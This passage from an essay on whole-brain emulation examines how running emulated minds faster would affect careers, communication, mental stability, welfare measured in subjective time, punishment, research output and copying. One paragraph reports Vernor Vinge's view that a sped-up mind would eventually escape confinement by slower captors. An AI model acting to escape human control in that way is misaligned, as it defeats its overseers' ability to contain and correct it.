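In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, Hanson predicts that the first emulations will run near human speed, but that most will soon move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed (250 to 4,000). His account describes a tradeoff near 1,000. Emulations slower than this can talk across a whole city without moving closer together, but their jobs change before their careers end, because Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks. At 1,000 times human speed, a fifty-year career takes 18 days. At 100 times,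 it takes six months, in which an economy that doubles every three weeks would grow about 400-fold.

The pressure to run that fast therefore depends on a forecast of extraordinary economic growth. At anything like today's growth rate, a worker at ten times human speed would finish a career in five years and have little reason to run faster. The upper limit depends on the size of cities, and Hanson expects typical speeds to fall slowly as cities spread. His estimate also requires hardware that makes a 1,000-fold speedup cheap. On the 20,000-chip machine described earlier, each subjective hour starts to cost noticeably more somewhere between a 5-fold and a 15-fold speedup, so price would limit speed long before city size did.

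### Why not run everyone as fast as is cheap?

If an hour of thought costs no more at high speed, there seems to be little reason to run slowly. Critics of Hanson's account have pointed out that 16 workers at 16 times human speed do as much thinking as 256 workers at human speed, and need only a sixteenth of the memory. Each fast worker also has fewer colleagues to keep informed.

Hanson replies that faster minds must sit closer together to talk naturally, and space near the centre of a city is expensive. He adds that most tasks need to be done at a particular time, with only a small reward for finishing much sooner. The critics respond that a fast mind on cheap land would still have millions of neighbours to talk to, and could slow down for the occasional distant call. Hanson counters that a job usually requires talking to particular people, who may not live nearby.

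The speed owners choose depends largely on the price of memory. If memory is cheap, spreading the work over many slow minds adds little cost, and Hanson's reasons can decide the speed. If memory makes up most of the cost, as on the 20,000-chip machine, owners will prefer a few minds running as fast as the chips allow.

The engineer Keith Henson imagines much faster emulations. In his scenario, which Hanson describes in *Henson On Ems*, emulations compete to seem attractive by running as fast as they can, about a million times human speed. About 30 million of them share a sphere 300 metres in radius, which sits in the ocean for cooling and uses a terawatt of power. That is 33 kilowatts per mind, about one 80-millionth of what a mind at that speed would use on today's chips. Hanson doubts that emulations would use speed to seem attractive, since anyone with money can buy it. He expects them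 to show off by talking cleverly instead.

### A day at a factor of 1,000

A reaction that takes a person 100 milliseconds takes 0.1 milliseconds for an emulation running 1,000 times faster. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can reach someone 15 kilometres away and return within one reaction time. Hanson gives this distance as the limit for meetings between such emulations. Optical fibre carries signals at about two-thirds the speed of light, which reduces the distance to ten kilometres. On a call between London and New York, each reply would arrive nearly a subjective minute late.

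| Speed-up factor | A 100-millisecond reaction takes | Farthest partner without noticeable delay | Height of a natural-feeling body | One calendar hour of talk lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 34 cm | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 1.7 mm | About six weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 15 m | 0.0017 mm | 114 years |

The body heights follow from how solid objects vibrate. An object a thousand times smaller than another of the same shape and material vibrates a thousand times faster, so a robot body that feels natural at a factor of 1,000 would be a millimetre or two tall. Hanson notes that gravity would seem very weak to its owner. If the robot stepped off a ledge its own height, it would fall for 19 subjective seconds, whereas a person falling their own height takes 0.6 seconds. Wind would seem much stronger, because a small body has a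 lot of surface for its weight. Most emulations would avoid these problems by working in virtual reality.

An emulation at this speed would find conversation with a biological human very slow. An hour's meeting would last 1,000 subjective hours, or about six weeks, and if the human took two seconds to consider a question, the emulation would wait 33 subjective minutes. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, describe an emulation that finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a dropped coffee mug is still falling. A fall from table height takes 0.4 seconds, or nearly seven subjective minutes, so the emulation would have time for only a short newspaper.

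The emulation could slow down for the meeting and experience only an hour, but its fast colleagues would live through six weeks without it. Anyone who regularly moves between the two speeds will keep falling behind one group or waiting for the other, which is a practical reason to expect separate societies at separate speeds. Hanson expects the faster ones to have higher status, and thinks cities might divide into districts by speed.

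### What high speed might do to the mind

People who run at different speeds also age at different rates, as Hanson observed in *If Uploads Come First*. If two emulations of the same forty-year-old woman run for a calendar year, one at human speed and the other at 1,000 times human speed, the first will have lived 41 years and the second 1,040.

Hanson doesn't think the second woman would still be employable. He argues that complex systems that adapt to one environment become harder to adapt to another, and that within a few subjective centuries a mind would be too inflexible to compete with younger ones. Three subjective centuries take 60 calendar years at a factor of 5 and under four months at a factor of 1,000.

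Many people become more set in their ways as they age, which gives this forecast some support. But nobody has lived much past 120, and old people have failing tissue as well as long experience, while an emulation need not have the failing tissue. It is fair to infer that some rigidity would build up, but "a few centuries" is a guess. Hanson's other claims about age are safer because they concern ages that people reach. He expects most emulations to be near the age at which people do their best work, which he puts at 50 or more, and to be calmer, more trusting and less inclined to crime than the young.

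Isolation would probably be a danger, since long periods without company harm many people and a faithful copy of a human brain would have the same weakness. Its severity would depend on who else runs at the same speed. Thousands of emulations at a factor of 1,000 could supply one another with conversation, news and entertainment. A lone emulation at that speed would depend on the outside world, and 2.7 subjective years would pass between one day's news and the next. The first very fast emulation would probably be in this position.

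Its senses would have the same problem. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second would give it a new image only every 17 subjective seconds. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Sandberg, points out that an emulated brain needs an emulated body and surroundings to work properly, and warns that virtual worlds like Second Life may be too boring. The surroundings would also have to run as fast as the mind. Hanson thinks good virtual reality would cost very little compared with the brain, so sensory deprivation looks avoidable if the builders plan for it. Nobody knows whether a human mind could stay interested for centuries, even in very good surroundings.

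Hanson expects emulations that can no longer compete to retire to slow speeds, which are cheap. But a slow retiree might not get much more life. It would face more wars, bankruptcies and changes of government in each subjective year, and Hanson suggests that the whole era of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time. At typical cloud prices, storage costs more than computing below 1/80 of human speed. If the era lasted two years, a retiree at that speed would live for nine more subjective days, compared with two years at human speed.

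### Whether a whole brain model can speed up together

Thinking depends on processes with very different speeds. A neuron fires in about a millisecond, hormone levels change over hours or weeks, and the brain rewires itself over years. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation*, a set of slides from a January 2025 workshop in Stockholm, argues that an emulation must reproduce regulatory processes across this whole range to think and feel like a human.

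In principle, it is easy to speed up all of an emulation's processes together. The program calculates every process in simulated time, so a faster machine speeds them all up without changing their relative timing. At a factor of 1,000, a monthly hormone cycle takes 43 minutes by an outside clock but still takes a month for the emulation.

Anything the program leaves out could cause problems, and a faster emulation would reach them sooner. The two brain models discussed earlier omit long-term changes in synapses, and a model might also omit slow chemical regulation that seems unimportant in a short test. If such an omission makes the mind unstable after ten subjective years, an emulation running in real time would become unstable after a decade, while one running 1,000 times faster would do so in less than four days. Running the emulation fast would let the builders discover the fault quickly,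 but they would be testing on a person. They would also struggle to distinguish a fault from normal change, because they could not observe how the person's biological brain would have changed over the same ten years.

Human sleep follows a cycle of about a day, which daylight normally keeps on time. An emulation that got its daylight through a window would go more than a subjective year between sunset and sunrise, so builders would need to simulate its days, meals and seasons at the same speed as its brain.

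### Whether a faster hour holds more welfare

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 1,000 subjective hours of pain if it is in pain for one calendar hour. If emulations can feel anything, someone has to decide whether this is as bad as 1,000 hours of pain for a biological human, or only as bad as one. The difference could dominate any estimate of total welfare in a world with many fast minds. Many of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expect digital minds' capacity for welfare to grow rapidly.

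Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time", which holds that when the length of an experience matters in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". Subjective duration here depends on how fast the brain's basic computations run, not on how long the experience seems. Speeding up an emulation makes all of these computations run faster, while a stimulant can make an hour feel longer without speeding them up. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle without arguing for it.

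Brian Tomasik's *Sentience and clock speed* (2011), an online discussion, contains two arguments for measuring welfare by subjective rather than objective time. Pablo Stafforini suggested that only the computation matters, and Tomasik agreed that if a happy feeling takes 20 steps, running those steps is worth the same at any speed. A mind sped up by a factor of 1,000 would then have 1,000 hours' worth of welfare in each calendar hour. Another participant appealed to relativity. Observers moving relative to each other can measure different times between the same two events, so a total based on objective time would depend on who measured it.

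The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects both arguments in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). The argument from relativity is easier to answer, because a clock that travels with the sufferer gives one definite length for the pain, and all observers can agree on its reading.

Mogensen's main argument is that nobody has explained what subjective duration is in a way that makes it matter. It must be something in the experience itself rather than a belief about how much time has passed, because a person who has six minutes of pain and thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. He examines two theories of what that something might be.

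According to Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to outside events. One student who lost control of his steering at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds this a plausible account of the feeling, but he sees no reason why faster thoughts alone should make a pain worse. They might make it more intense, for instance by giving the sufferer more time to dread what comes next, but that would not make the pain longer.

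Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it fills more of them. Some experiments point to such frames. Michael Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of lines with small sideways shifts. Viewers saw two opposite shifts cancel out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But with shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the last two were closer together. This suggests that vision updates in blocks.

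Even if experience does come in frames, Mogensen doubts that counting them measures how bad a pain is. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it might have just one frame for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. Eight hours of pain would then be no worse for it than one second. He considers two other ways in which the number of frames could matter:

- **Sharper peaks.** A mind with more frames might notice brief spikes of pain that a slower one averages out. Some philosophers hold that badness rises faster than intensity. If it rises with the square, a pain that alternates equally between intensities of 2 and 8 has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5 has a badness of 25. The extra frames make no difference to a pain that was steady all along.
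- **Fewer gaps.** Perhaps pain comes in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them, and a faster mind packs the bursts more closely. If each burst lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing all the gaps makes the pain at most 1 + *y*/*x* times worse. With bursts and gaps of equal length, it could only double. To make it 1,000 times worse, bursts would have to fill just a thousandth of an ordinary painful hour. And even then, the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time.

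Many people find a thought experiment about simulation more persuasive than any theory. In it, tiny probes record everything in a woman's nervous system from birth to death, and after she dies, programmers replay the recording as a conscious simulation. They run it once in less than an hour and again over decades. Neither version of her can tell which replay she is in, so both lives seem equally good.

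Mogensen denies that two experiences must be equally bad just because the person having them couldn't tell them apart. He imagines a mind with almost no memory feeling a constant pain for one second, and the same mind feeling it for two. Every moment of the shorter pain has an exact match in the longer one, but the longer one is surely worse. To the point that both replays run the same computation, he replies that abstract models of computation leave out time, which critics have long considered a defect in them as models of the mind.

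His example is weaker for emulations, however. A mind that ran for two seconds would go through twice as many steps as one that ran at the same speed for one second, whereas a slowed-down emulation goes through the same steps with more time between them. A commenter on Mogensen's summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, made the related objection that lowering a processor's clock speed doesn't slow the signals inside it, but only lengthens the pause before the next step. The commenter thought such a pause should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. On the 20,000-chip machine, much of the gain from a factor of 1 to a factor of 5 comes from removing such idle time.

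Measuring the length of experiences by clock time also gives odd results if owners slow emulations down. An owner could make one pleasant subjective hour count as 1,000 hours of happiness by spreading it over six weeks. In an earlier version of his paper, Mogensen gave some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor subjective time is fundamental, and that something other than length explains why longer pains are worse. The number of steps could be the explanation, but this would need an account of which steps count.

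Another argument compares duration with intensity. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, a 2020 Rethink Priorities report on animals that take in information faster than people do, Jason Schukraft argues that how much a shock hurts matters more than its voltage, so felt length should matter more than clock time. Mogensen answers that the parallel only shows that the length of the pain matters more than how long its cause lasted, and a clock can measure the length of the pain. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the argument seems irrelevant to theories of welfare that aren't based on pleasure and pain. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, a woman who wants her children to be happy doesn't get more of what she wants by thinking faster.

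Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences in the speed of experience between animals at 70%. Mogensen prefers 10% to 30%, though he doesn't consider his view very stable. Suppose someone applies the 10% figure to emulations, giving the subjective principle that chance, counting clock time otherwise, and averaging the two. They would value a calendar hour lived at 1,000 times normal speed at about 100 ordinary hours. At 30%, it would be worth about 300. Not everyone accepts averaging under moral doubt, but anyone who does would need to be nearly certain that the subjective principle is false before giving a calendar hour the same weight for fast and slow minds.

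### Punishment, suffering and a right to real time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what a four-year prison sentence should mean for an emulation. For one running at 1,000 times human speed, four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, many times longer than Hanson thinks a mind stays flexible. Four subjective years might be long enough to reform the prisoner, but they would protect the public for only a day and a half. Running the prisoner at human speed would make the two lengths equal, but the prisoner would then return to a fast society in which 4,000 subjective years had passed. A court would have to decide what the sentence was meant to achieve before setting its length.

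Accidents could be worse than sentences because nobody would have chosen them. If a fault left an emulation in distress from Friday evening until staff returned 60 hours later, it would suffer for twelve and a half subjective days at a factor of 5, and for nearly seven years at 1,000. At that higher speed, even a one-minute response would leave it waiting for almost 17 hours. A thief with a stolen copy could do this deliberately, and Hanson expects most emulations to fear theft partly because it could lead to torture. Seven subjective years of distress could change a person's memory and character however long they took by the clock, so the harm does not depend entirely on how the dispute about welfare is resolved.

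According to Gizmodo, Sandberg suggested assuming that an emulation may have the same mental processes as the brain it copies, and he proposed virtual painkillers for emulated mice. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a similar principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. Sandberg has also warned that a human emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes. That danger grows at high speed, because a mind that can't call for help may endure subjective years before anyone checks on it.

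Sandberg also asked whether an emulation should have a right to live in real time, so that it can take a proper part in the society of biological humans. Such a right could protect an emulation whose owner speeds it up until it can no longer talk to its family, or slows it down to save money. The right would cost almost nothing on hardware where cost rises in proportion to speed, but it would be expensive on the 20,000-chip machine, where an hour of thought costs five times as much in real time as it does at five times that speed.

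A right to run in real time might also protect the wrong thing. If most of an emulation's friends and colleagues run 1,000 times faster, living in real time cuts it off from them, and a right to keep pace with its own society would serve it better. A right to refuse a change of speed would cover both cases without obliging anyone to buy faster hardware. A right to the hardware itself would be harder to grant, because emulations can copy themselves and every new copy would have the same claim to a machine that ran it in real time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe how free copying combined with guaranteed support could exhaust a society's resources.

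## Converting thinking speed into useful output

Most work includes waiting as well as thinking. Engineers wait for parts and negotiators wait for the other side's answer, and running their minds faster shortens neither wait. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors, also gives the gain from a faster mind:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a task's time that a person at human speed spends thinking, s is the speed-up factor for thinking, and S is how many times faster the whole task is finished. The rest of the task, 1 − p, takes as long as before. Suppose half of a 100-day project is thinking. At 1,000 times human speed, that half takes 72 minutes, but the other half still takes 50 days, so the project is finished only about twice as fast.

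| Share of the task that is thinking | Gain at a factor of 5 | At 100 | At 1,000 | At 1,000,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 91 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and waiting takes up the rest, faster thinking can speed up the project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). When thinking is 5 times faster, which is about what hardware like today's might allow, a little waiting reduces the gain only slightly. When it is 1,000 times faster, the amount of waiting matters more than any further increase in speed. Raising the thinking share from 90% to 99% then makes the project finish about nine times faster, while raising the thinking speed from 1,000 to a million makes almost no difference.

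However, the law describes how soon one project ends, and a fast mind can work on several at once. In a project that is 90% thinking, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person is busy for less than 1% of the calendar time. It could run about 110 projects at once if there were enough laboratories and customers. Its total output would then be about 1,000 times a person's, though no single project would finish more than ten times faster.

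### Four kinds of work

The shares in this table are assumptions for illustration, since nobody has measured them for emulations.

| Work | Share that is thinking | What else it needs | Gain at 5 | Gain at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | 99% | Missing papers, computer checks, review | 4.8 | 91 |
| Writing software | 94% | Test runs, users' reactions | 4.0 | 16 |
| Laboratory biology | 40% | Experiments, equipment, supplies | 1.5 | 1.7 |
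| Negotiating with biological humans | 20% | Their replies | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Mathematicians need very little from the outside world. In *The Temporal Singularity*, a paper on sped-up simulated societies, Spigler (2018) also expects computer science and philosophy to need little outside data. The main thing emulated mathematicians would still need is review. Colleagues running at the same speed could provide it, but biological mathematicians would soon have centuries of proofs to read.

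A programmer who spends half an hour of an eight-hour day waiting for computers has a thinking share of 94%. The owner could cut the wait by buying more computers, which would cost little compared with a mind that runs on 20,000 chips. Users are harder to speed up. Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that the time needed to find a program's bugs depends on how long it usually runs between failures. More testers can find bugs sooner, but some faults appear only when people use the program or when it interacts with the physical world, and the wait for those can't be shortened.

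In biology, cells divide and mice age at their own rate. If a 100-week project needs 40 weeks of thought and 60 of experiments, faster thinking alone can't finish it in under 60 weeks. But if the extra thinking lets the researcher drop half the experiments, or run them in parallel, the project could take about 30 weeks. That would double the maximum overall speed-up from about 1.7 times to 3.3. Laboratories probably have some spare capacity for this, because most close at night while the researchers sleep. Particle accelerators and large telescopes don't, since they already run around the clock.

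Faster equipment would help too, within limits. Sandberg notes that machines respond more slowly the larger they are, so fast equipment has to be small. Fast sensors also get a weaker signal, since a camera that takes 1,000 times as many pictures per second collects a thousandth of the light for each one. And somebody first has to build the new equipment with tools that run at the old speed.

In a negotiation, the slowest participant sets the pace. Thinking faster helps an emulation prepare, but it reaches a deal hardly any sooner. The emulation could use copies of itself to talk to many people at once, or ask those people to send emulations of their own. Sandberg expects that fast systems will have reason to deal mostly with each other and limit their contact with humans. Since the delay comes from a person, removing it means leaving that person out of the decision. Even then, a fast negotiator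 would have to wait for the relevant facts or guess.

These cases show that extra thinking can sometimes replace experiments, which Amdahl's law ignores. Economists have a more flexible formula, given here with equal weights for its two inputs:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on AI research, uses a formula of this kind. L is the amount of thinking, K is the computing power available for experiments, Y is the pace of progress, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If K stays at 1 and ρ is −1, the formula matches Amdahl's law for a task that is half thinking, and 1,000 times as much thinking only doubles the pace. If ρ is −0.2, which the essay uses as an example, the same increase in thinking makes progress 10 times faster, and the maximum speedup rises from 2 times to 32 times. The right value of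 ρ surely differs between fields, so a confident claim about what fast emulations could achieve in a field such as biology relies on an unstated guess about ρ.

### The time chamber

Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers what speed alone would be worth to people. The chamber comes from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and between openings a year passes for the two people inside, a speedup of 365 times. Nothing, including messages, can enter or leave during that year.

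Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for the chamber. If a researcher's hard drive fails, or one email would settle a question, the work may have to wait until the door opens. A small group without outside critics can easily waste months on a mistake. The occupants also age, so someone who went in to earn a dozen doctorates would spend their best years inside. The chamber would mainly help people in races, such as hedge fund analysts trying to beat a rival to an idea. It would also suit things that only need to get older, like wine or the animals in a study of ageing. Branwen concludes that a world with such chambers would look much like ours.

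Branwen argues that most of this chamber's handicaps wouldn't apply to fast emulations. People who doubt that such emulations would matter may be picturing the chamber. An emulation could stay online, though a web page that takes a second to load would take six subjective minutes. It could switch to another task while it waited, or slow down to real time. It would use the outside world's power stations and chip factories instead of bringing its own supplies. Its body wouldn't age. Twelve doctorates at five years each would take 60 subjective years, or 60 calendar days at a factor of 365. Those 60 subjective years are well short of the few centuries after which Hanson expects a mind to become too rigid.

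This is a good reply to anyone who imagines an emulated mind cut off from the world, but much of the waiting remains. The emulated biologist still has to wait for up to 60 weeks of experiments.

Branwen also argues that a faster general mind would be useful even if critics are right that specialised software would beat it at every narrow task. As the software gets faster, the person directing it takes up a growing share of the total time, so anyone who wants quicker results will want a faster mind in that role. The argument is sound, but the faster mind need not be an emulation. If purpose-built AI arrives decades before emulation, as current forecasts suggest, it will probably already be directing the software.

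The value of speed is easiest to estimate in races to act first. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond lead in share trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Much of that money comes from slower traders, so the figure is a poor measure of what society gains. He also reports Bostrom's rule that a discovery is worth whatever the world gains by having the answer earlier. If someone else would have found a proof in ten years, finding it now is worth ten years of its use. Some answers are useless if they arrive late, such as a forecast of tomorrow's weather that takes three days to compute.

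### How slow ordinary computers would seem

A fast mind would also find its own computers slow. At a 1,000-fold speedup, a 3-gigahertz processor seems to run at 3 megahertz, about the speed of a home computer around 1980, and an hour's computation takes six subjective weeks. If computers double in speed every two calendar years, the mind waits 2,000 subjective years for each doubling. If its own hardware improves at the same rate, other computers never catch up with it.

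In their talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman count "subjectively slower computers" as an advantage for emulated researchers, who could keep better track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. They also imagine an arms race in which one side has a four-year lead, as the United States had with the atomic bomb. If that side had emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety measures.

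Emulated researchers running 1,000 times faster than humans would get 4,000 subjective years of thinking from a four-year lead, but only four years of computer time. If training a large AI system takes three months, they would wait 250 subjective years for it, then have to test it and perhaps start again. Safety work that needs only pen and paper would therefore gain far more than work that depends on training and testing real systems. At a speedup of 5, which is more realistic for early hardware, the four-year lead becomes 20 subjective years.

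Emulations could compensate by buying more computers. Hanson, in *Em Software Engineering Bleg*, expects emulations and ordinary computers to get cheaper together, because both run on similar hardware. He also expects the price of hardware to fall faster than its speed rises, so software that can run on many processors at once would become steadily more attractive. Some problems are hard to split up this way. Branwen's example is linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints and probably can't be divided efficiently among many processors, though quick approximations are often good enough.

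### One fast mind or a hundred copies

One emulated mind running at 100 times real time and 100 copies running in real time both produce 100 subjective hours of thought per calendar hour. Which finishes a task first depends on what Sandberg calls the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Adding up a million numbers has a short critical path. With enough processors, a computer can add all the numbers in pairs at once, then add the results in pairs, and reach the total in 20 rounds. Calculating the orbits of three bodies that attract one another has a long critical path, because each position depends on the one just before it. Much of science and engineering falls between these two cases. A hundred programmers can fix a hundred separate bugs at once, but nobody could have designed the transistor until others had worked out the basics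 of electricity.

Suppose a project needs 100 subjective years of thought, and it could go to either 100 copies running at human speed or one mind running 100 times faster. If the longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes one subjective year, either could finish in a year. If that chain takes ten subjective years, the copies need at least ten years, while the fast mind still needs one. When the work is purely thinking, the fast mind never finishes later than the copies, and it doesn't need to share information with colleagues.

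The copies can also attend 100 meetings at once, and they age a hundredth as fast by the calendar. They start with the same blind spots, so at first they are poor at catching one another's mistakes, but they can diverge and try different approaches.

Running more copies also makes better use of hardware like today's than speeding up one mind. By the estimates given earlier, two million chips could hold 100 emulations running at 5 to 8 times human speed, for a total of 500 to 800 subjective hours per calendar hour. A single mind using all the chips would run at only 11 to 90 times human speed. Speed is therefore worth buying only when the critical path is long and the deadline matters a great deal.

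Owners can also combine speed with copying. Hanson suggests that one software engineer could sketch a design and then split into many temporary copies, each writing one part and negotiating with the others about how the parts connect. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a similar arrangement for purpose-built AI, replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 systems that each think 30 times faster than a human. That is 900 times as much thinking, but a task in which every step depends on the last would go only 30 times faster.

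### Diminishing returns to research

Even when nothing has to wait, twice as much thinking may not produce twice as much progress. Hanson makes this argument against a scenario in which a million emulated researchers, each 100 times as productive as the average researcher and running at a million times human speed, replace the thousand people in a field. If progress scaled proportionally, it would be 100 billion times faster, and three centuries of research would take a tenth of a second.

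Hanson raises several objections. A million minds at that speed would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously first. The researchers with the best records were partly lucky, and copies of them in other fields wouldn't do as well. Most useful innovation doesn't come from formal research. Where people have measured it, progress seems to rise with something closer to the square root of the number of researchers. He adds that if progress did rise in proportion to research, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster than others, and they don't.

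Under the square-root rule, 100 times as much research gives 10 times the progress, and 1,000 times as much gives about 32 times. With 1,000 times the research, a century of progress would take around three years, instead of the five weeks it would take if progress were proportional to research.

But the measurements come from adding researchers, which isn't the same as speeding them up. When a field doubles in size, researchers unknowingly repeat each other's work more often and spend more time keeping up with the rest. A single fast researcher avoids both problems. Other causes of diminishing returns would affect any researcher, especially that the easiest discoveries come first. Output therefore probably grows faster than the square root of speed, but less than proportionally. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence, because each country can use what the others discover.

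Hanson used the argument to defend a forecast that, without emulations, human-level AI built by ordinary methods would take centuries. That forecast now looks far too slow, although this doesn't refute the square-root rule. He also thinks physical waiting matters less than many people assume. Fields that depend only moderately on slow physical processes could spend more money to get around them, and would lose only some of their speed.

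### Would a fast dog ever understand algebra?

Some critics accept that faster thinking gives more results but doubt that it gives better ones. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. He called a sped-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for minds that are qualitatively better. He still took the weak form seriously, because he thought a person whose captors thought a million times more slowly would eventually find a way out of confinement.

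In *Genius dogs*, a playful post to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) argued that even a dog could do what a superintelligence does if it ran fast enough. A person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computation by following simple written rules, as a Turing machine does. If whatever a superintelligence does is a computation, a fast enough person could do it by hand. For dogs, Bostrom proposed training twenty poodles to press a paw in response to coloured lights, then emulating them. The emulations would run back and forth along a virtual tape, following the instructions written on it. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority's answer would count, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock.

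Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), was that a fast dog could count as a superintelligence by raw computing power, but not by his own definition of smartness. The poodle example supports the second answer, because the poodles would understand nothing of what they computed. The intelligence would be in the program on the tape, which somebody else would have to write.

The dogs would also be very slow. Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain would take 10^15 operations per second. If the dogs took a second over each operation, one second of human-level thought would take them 32 million years, or 32 years at a million times their normal speed. The post shows that speed could in principle make up for any limit, given the right program, but this has little bearing on what a fast mind would achieve by its own thinking.

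A better reply to Vinge's objection is that emulated people, unlike his sped-up dog, can already do the kind of thinking that produces science. A thousand years of human thought can clearly add up to new insight, since most of what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first is a long series of discoveries, each building on earlier ones. But those centuries also had millions of people and a great many experiments, and a single mind would lack most of that variety. Individuals have limits too. Some people never grasp linear algebra however long they study it, and more years might not help them. The objection is therefore right about the quality of thought, but it gives no reason to think that speed is useless. A sped-up physicist would do the usual work of a physicist much sooner, but might never have an idea that was beyond her at normal speed.

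### Accelerated simulated societies

A society running at the same speed would have the variety that a lone mind lacks. Spigler imagines a group of artificial minds in a simulated world, working on science and technology faster than people outside. If they invented better computers, their simulation could run faster, and they could invent the next computers sooner still. Even if the minds became no cleverer, thousands or millions of years of their history might then pass in a short time outside the simulation. Spigler calls this a "Temporal Singularity".

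He estimates that such a society could start with 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The lower figure assumes 10^16 FLOP/s per mind, enough for 100 minds in real time or 10 at ten times that speed. It also assumes that the computing power a mind needs rises in proportion to its speed, and that the simulated world needs almost none. If computers kept improving at their historical rate, the largest supercomputer would become powerful enough between 2020 and 2040, and a home workstation between 2055 and 2075.

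At the rate used earlier for brain models, about 15,000 H100 chips supply 10^18 FLOP/s, so the lower figure is already achievable. The upper figure would take 15 million chips, most of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. But Spigler's estimate is for efficient artificial minds, and he says detailed brain emulation is unlikely to be the cheapest kind. If one emulation needs 20,000 chips, the hardware he expects to run 100 minds couldn't hold even one emulation, and 100 emulations would need two million chips, mainly for memory.

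Spigler accepts that the simulated society would always need the outside world for experiments, maintenance and manufacturing, and that this might limit the speed of any runaway progress. He suggests that the inhabitants alternate between fast work inside the simulation and tests outside, and plan the outside work so that many people or machines could do it in parallel.

Suppose each generation of chips doubles the society's speed and takes two years, one for design and one for manufacture. If the society could design chips instantly, each generation would take one year. After ten years the society would be about 1,000 times faster than when it started, compared with 32 times if people outside had designed the chips. The doublings would still come only once a year unless the society also sped up the factories. At 1,000 times human speed, it would otherwise wait 1,000 subjective years for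 each new generation of chips.

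## Adding the enhancements that only emulations could have

Besides running an emulation faster, its owner could copy, save or edit it. Copying and saving would work even if nobody understood how a brain produces thought, but editing would take either that understanding or a great deal of trial and error. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveyed what such minds might gain and concluded that nearly every advantage other than better hardware and copying depends on how easily someone can modify a mind.

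### Copying a trained worker

People need two or three decades of growing up and schooling before they can do most skilled jobs, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising an American child costs $216,000 to $252,000. A copy of a trained emulation can start work as soon as there is hardware to run it. Suppose training takes 20,000 subjective hours, and 20 more years of improvement in computer memory bring the price down to $15 an hour. The training would cost $300,000, or $300 per worker if the employer makes 1,000 copies.

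Copying would also change how employers train workers. Hanson expects employers to want workers who perform consistently but trainees whose results vary widely, because they can train many and copy only the best. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, then starting the next round from the most successful copy. A school comparing teaching methods has to use pupils who differ from one another, and it can't duplicate the best one. Training and selecting copies is probably the safest way to improve an emulation, since it doesn't require altering the emulation's brain.

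The copies start with the same blind spots, so a scam that fools one will probably fool them all. If the training missed something important, every copy will lack it.

### Short-lived copies and saved states

If an emulation works twelve hours a day, as Hanson assumes, its employer also pays for the twelve hours it spends asleep or at leisure. The employer could instead copy the emulation when it is fresh, have the copy do one task, and then end the copy. Hanson calls such a copy a "spur" and estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. He expects spurs to do most of the work, often in tasks lasting about an hour.

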